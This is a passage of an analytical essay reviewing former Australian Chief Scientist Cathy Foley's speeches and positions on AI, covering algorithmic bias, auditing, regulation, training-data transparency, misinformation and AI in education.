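In the full text, which the Office of the Chief Scientist published, she began by crediting AI with helping to raise the first international alarm about the pandemic, track the virus, and find and test vaccines. She then used social media as a warning, because people had taken it up before anyone had dealt with bullying, false news or the ownership of data. "We didn’t get the checks and balances in place first," she said, and she expected AI to amplify the risks.

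Foley's main example of bias was credit scoring, which she took from work by the Australian Human Rights Commission. A lender might train a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. If the lender rarely lent to young women, the model has few records of them repaying and may score a reliable applicant too low. Foley said women, Indigenous people and young people were the most likely to suffer from this. She wanted a "right to be me", so that a system would treat her as an individual and not as an average of people like her.

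If that right is taken literally, using any statistical model would violate it, because such models work by comparing each applicant with earlier ones. The right is more workable as a limit on which decisions a company may leave to a model and how much it may rely on the score.

Foley asked for a more diverse digital workforce, for transparency about algorithms, their data and where organisations use them, and for accountability. She was tentative about accountability, saying she was keen to hear more about auditing algorithms and disclosing their assumptions to the public. Auditing was probably the most practical idea in the speech. An auditor could give the lender's model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This works even if nobody can explain the model's inner workings. A diverse team may be more likely to think of this test, but hiring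 one does not change the loan records the model learned from.

Foley was firmest about job interviews, saying she was "frankly horrified" that companies used AI to interview candidates and that it should not happen. Her objection was mainly about inequality, since AI would make the decisions for lower-skilled jobs while the rich kept finding work through people they knew. She did not object to software that only sorts applications. This seems inconsistent with her argument, because sorting software can reject someone before any person has read the application, and people with good contacts can avoid it just as easily.

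Foley was undecided about using machine learning to predict who will reoffend in domestic violence cases. She had read a study suggesting that it might do this better than people, which could let police step in earlier. But she was not sure that anyone could fix the problems of bias well enough to use it.

Foley listed an AI Safety Commissioner among the ideas for the government to consider, without endorsing it. The Human Rights Commission had recommended the role to provide technical expertise and build public trust. The government later chose an AI Safety Institute, which also provides technical expertise. Haymet (2026), Foley's successor as Chief Scientist, mentioned the institute in a speech at the same Melbourne centre.

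### Regulation and guardrails

By June 2022 Foley was talking about regulation. *ATxSG 2022* (Wodecki, 2022) reports, mostly in paraphrase, her video address to a technology conference in Singapore. She said people needed to understand how AI systems reached their decisions, and that large technology companies held "an extraordinary amount of power" because of the data they could collect. She said regulation would be needed to create a more even playing field, but that it should protect the public without stifling innovation.

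Foley gave genetically modified food as an example of what happens when a technology loses public trust. Australia's national scheme of 2001 did not cover marketing and trade, so each state could still restrict the crops for commercial reasons. A farmer might therefore be unable to grow a crop that the national regulator had approved as safe. AI could run into a similar problem if Australia divided responsibility for it among regulators with different aims.

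Foley also wanted people to have more control over their own data, and Wodecki reported her support for the Consumer Data Right. This scheme lets customers, for example, have their bank send their records to a rival that might offer a better loan. It was a reasonable answer to the power of companies that hold customer records, but it was not designed for text that a developer has already copied from the internet to train a model.

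On 2 October 2023, Foley gave a video speech, *Building trust in AI*, to a meeting of engineering academy presidents in Kyoto. She called for guardrails built on transparency, privacy and diversity. Her principles had changed since 2021. Diversity was now less about who worked in the industry and more about whether the data reflected real people, which addresses the lender's problem more directly. She also treated accountability as a result of transparency instead of a separate principle. That seems like a step back, because a borrower who can see how a lender's model works still needs someone with the power to make the lender reconsider.

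On the new topic of privacy, Foley argued that people learn by making mistakes and that a permanent digital record makes this harder. She had given a more everyday example in Melbourne, saying she would happily share data from a fitness app with her doctor but would be appalled if her insurer got it.

She did not say whether the guardrails should be voluntary or binding, a question the government was considering at the time. She told the Kyoto meeting about the government's consultation, but not about the expert report the NSTC had commissioned.

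### Are ChatGPT's inputs known?

Foley made a claim in the Kyoto speech that needs checking. She said, "No one knows how ChatGPT works, but the inputs are known," and added that the instructions were known too.

The first half is roughly right. Engineers know how an LLM calculates each token, but they cannot look through its billions of parameters and find out why it gave a particular answer.

The second half depends on what she meant by "inputs". If she meant the question a user types, she was right, but this tells the user very little about the system. If she meant the training data, OpenAI knew what it had used and the public did not. OpenAI had published a broad breakdown of GPT-3's data in 2020, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Bell and colleagues had complained about this kind of secrecy in the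 rapid response report. OpenAI also had not published the standing instructions it gave ChatGPT, although some users had got the chatbot to produce what looked like them.

Foley probably did mean the data. She then said that people who know a system's inputs and design can put its results in context and use their judgement. The kindest reading is that she was contrasting what developers choose, such as data and design, with what a model learns during training. Developers can know what they choose and could disclose it. But as a description of what the public knew in October 2023, her claim was wrong. She had been closer to the truth in Melbourne two years earlier. According to the text from the Office of the Chief Scientist, she said then that people could not see how deep learning algorithms worked or which data they used.

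The mistake matters because her case for trust depends on people being able to see the inputs. If companies keep the inputs secret, someone has to make them disclose more. The EU's AI Act now partly does this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

Even full disclosure would help less with ChatGPT than with a lender's model. Someone who learns that a lender uses postcodes can check whether they are a proxy for race, but a list of the websites used to train an LLM would not explain why it made up an Act of Parliament.

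### The risks she named

In Melbourne and Singapore, Foley talked mostly about bias, privacy, misinformation and the power of large companies. In Kyoto she added jobs, the arts and democracy, which she introduced as other people's concerns before saying she shared them. She called the arts "our most cherished human capability". Her strongest warning was about misinformation, which she thought threatened social cohesion and even people's shared sense of reality.

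Neither of her AI speeches discusses human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The nearest she came was in 2021, when she said good principles would help prevent "HAL taking over the cockpit", a reference to the spaceship computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She also raised the question of AI that creates its own AI, which she called "futuristic, and perhaps also prescient". Both remarks were asides, and her more serious point about control was that the hidden workings of deep learning made it difficult to hold anyone responsible for the results.

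In Kyoto she said only that people differed over how risky current and future AI was. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed the public statement on extinction four months earlier, so she had probably heard of it. She may have thought the risk remote, or not wanted to take a position on it as a government adviser speaking abroad.

Foley's published speeches are weak evidence of what she thought about AI. She spoke at more than 300 events during her term, according to the Office of the Chief Scientist, and she also gave the government unpublished advice.

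The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2023) had scheduled Foley's office for a hearing on 1 June 2023, the day the generative AI report came out, but excused it without asking any questions. In *Australia's outgoing Chief Scientist Dr Cathy Foley*, Senator Jess Walsh summarised Foley's last appearance before the committee, in late 2024, and mentioned manufacturing and quantum technology but not AI. Foley was a regular witness, so she may well have answered questions about AI at other hearings.

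### The end of her term

Foley sounded less cautious in a farewell speech on 25 November 2024, when she said that Australians needed to back themselves "instead of fearing the consequences of AI", robotics, automation and new forms of energy. She thought the country was too averse to risk and gave the example of data sharing, where she said caution would hold back health and social planning.

That is in tension with her earlier worries about privacy. The two views are compatible if medical researchers can use people's health data and insurers cannot, but she did not explain how to keep the data from spreading. It is also unclear whether she had changed her mind about AI. She gave the 2021 speech to a centre for AI ethics and the 2024 one to a forum on innovation policy, and most speakers would have changed their emphasis to suit the audience.

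In her farewell speech, Foley also said that AI and high-performance computing needed more data centres and more energy to run them. She expected this need to start limiting Australia's use of AI within "just a couple of years". The NSTC had begun a project on expensive research infrastructure of this kind, and she left that project for her successor.

Foley's international work on AI led to few public commitments. In June 2024 she met Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and their American, British and New Zealand counterparts in Ottawa. In *Statement on harnessing science and technology to address the challenges of today* (Foley and Nemer, 2024), the five advisers wrote that they had discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI. They agreed on the need to manage the risks of technology in order to gain its benefits, but proposed nothing specific to AI. Foley also worked with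 the chief science advisers of the United States, India and Japan on a more concrete project. The Office of the Chief Scientist credits the group with supporting the creation of AI-ENGAGE, a collaboration on agricultural technology.

Foley appears to have said little in public about AI since leaving the post. An "ex-Chief Scientist" quoted on the subject in August 2026 was her predecessor, Alan Finkel.

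### Science and education

Foley is most enthusiastic about AI as a research tool. In Kyoto, she called herself "a strong proponent of the power of AI to accelerate discovery". She mentioned RNA research and new materials for the energy transition. She also expected machine learning and quantum technology together to transform medicine.

Foley's main paper on research standards, the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Clarifying the distinctions between research integrity, research quality, excellence, and impact* (2023), does not discuss AI. The paper, which her office also calls "Trust in Science", separates integrity, which is about how researchers behave, from quality, which is about how well they do the work. A scientist who invents data lacks integrity, while one who picks the wrong statistical method has done poor work. Foley thought people too often treated poor work as a lack of integrity,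 and that this damaged trust in science. By her definitions, the two wrong numbers in the generative AI report were failures of quality, and there is no sign of misconduct.

She published the paper in August 2023, when researchers could already use ChatGPT to write articles and risked citing references that did not exist. Her distinction could have helped a university decide whether such a researcher had been careless or dishonest, but she did not address this. The paper does list growing misinformation as one reason people distrust science. The NSTC started a study of misinformation during her term, and Haymet reported in April 2026 that it had recently published the findings.

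Foley spent much more of her time on open access to research. She proposed that a central body negotiate national agreements with academic publishers, so that everyone in Australia could read their full catalogues and anyone in the world could read articles led by Australian researchers. In her farewell speech, she had in mind people who now have to pay to read research, such as teachers, students, health professionals and public servants. Her argument was not about AI developers, although they would presumably like easier access too.

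While in office, Foley said very little about AI in schools and universities. In *Pursuing personal and professional transformation at university*, a speech in Sydney in April 2023, she mentioned generative AI once, as something that had arrived since the government wrote its 2015 research priorities. She did not discuss chatbots in teaching or exams, although several states had by then blocked ChatGPT in public schools. She told the students that their working lives would include quantum computers, electric vehicles and a base on the moon, but the only AI she listed was in self-driving cars.

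She was more direct in 2025, on a panel at a reunion for Macquarie University graduates. The university's *AI and the human element* (2025) quotes her prediction that AI could open up access to education: "It means that it’s a tutor for every student." In the same article, another panellist warned about hype, and the moderator warned that AI can be confidently wrong.

There was some evidence for her optimism at the event. Macquarie University had tried out a chatbot that answered questions about courses and administration for 15,000 students, and its head of AI reported that student performance improved by up to 10%. That figure is the best result, however, and the university did not explain what it had compared. Foley's argument about job interviews also applies here, since richer families could keep paying for human tutors while poorer students got only the software. The software might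 still be better than no tutor, but access would not be equal.

### AI's place in her work

AI was a small part of Foley's job. From August 2022 until the end of her term, she chaired the Critical Technologies Hub's science node, which advised on how Australian research in critical technologies compared with other countries'. AI was one of the seven fields on the government's 2023 list of these technologies. But in describing her advice on particular technologies, the Office of the Chief Scientist lists semiconductors, batteries, robotics, vaccine manufacturing and the processing of critical minerals, but not AI.

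She also led the consultation behind the National Science and Research Priorities, holding roundtables with more than 700 people. The government released the five priorities in August 2024:

- reaching net zero
- supporting healthy communities
- elevating Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander knowledge systems
- protecting the environment
- building a secure and resilient nation

None of the priorities mentions AI, but that is weak evidence of how important she thought it was. The priorities are goals, and they don't mention quantum technology either, though she cared about it most.

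Foley's work on quantum technology shows what she did for a field she prioritised. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist, she led development of Australia's first National Quantum Strategy and chaired the committee that advised on it. She also ran nine workshops to introduce quantum researchers to industries from mining to sport, and gave the government technical advice on a proposal by the company PsiQuantum to build a quantum computer in Australia. Of the 36 published speeches her office lists, seven were about quantum technology or given at quantum events, and two have AI in the title.

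This was partly because she had spent her research career on superconductors and could judge a quantum proposal herself. She was closer to an informed outsider on AI, and in early 2023 she had described her role as finding the best researchers to answer the government's question.
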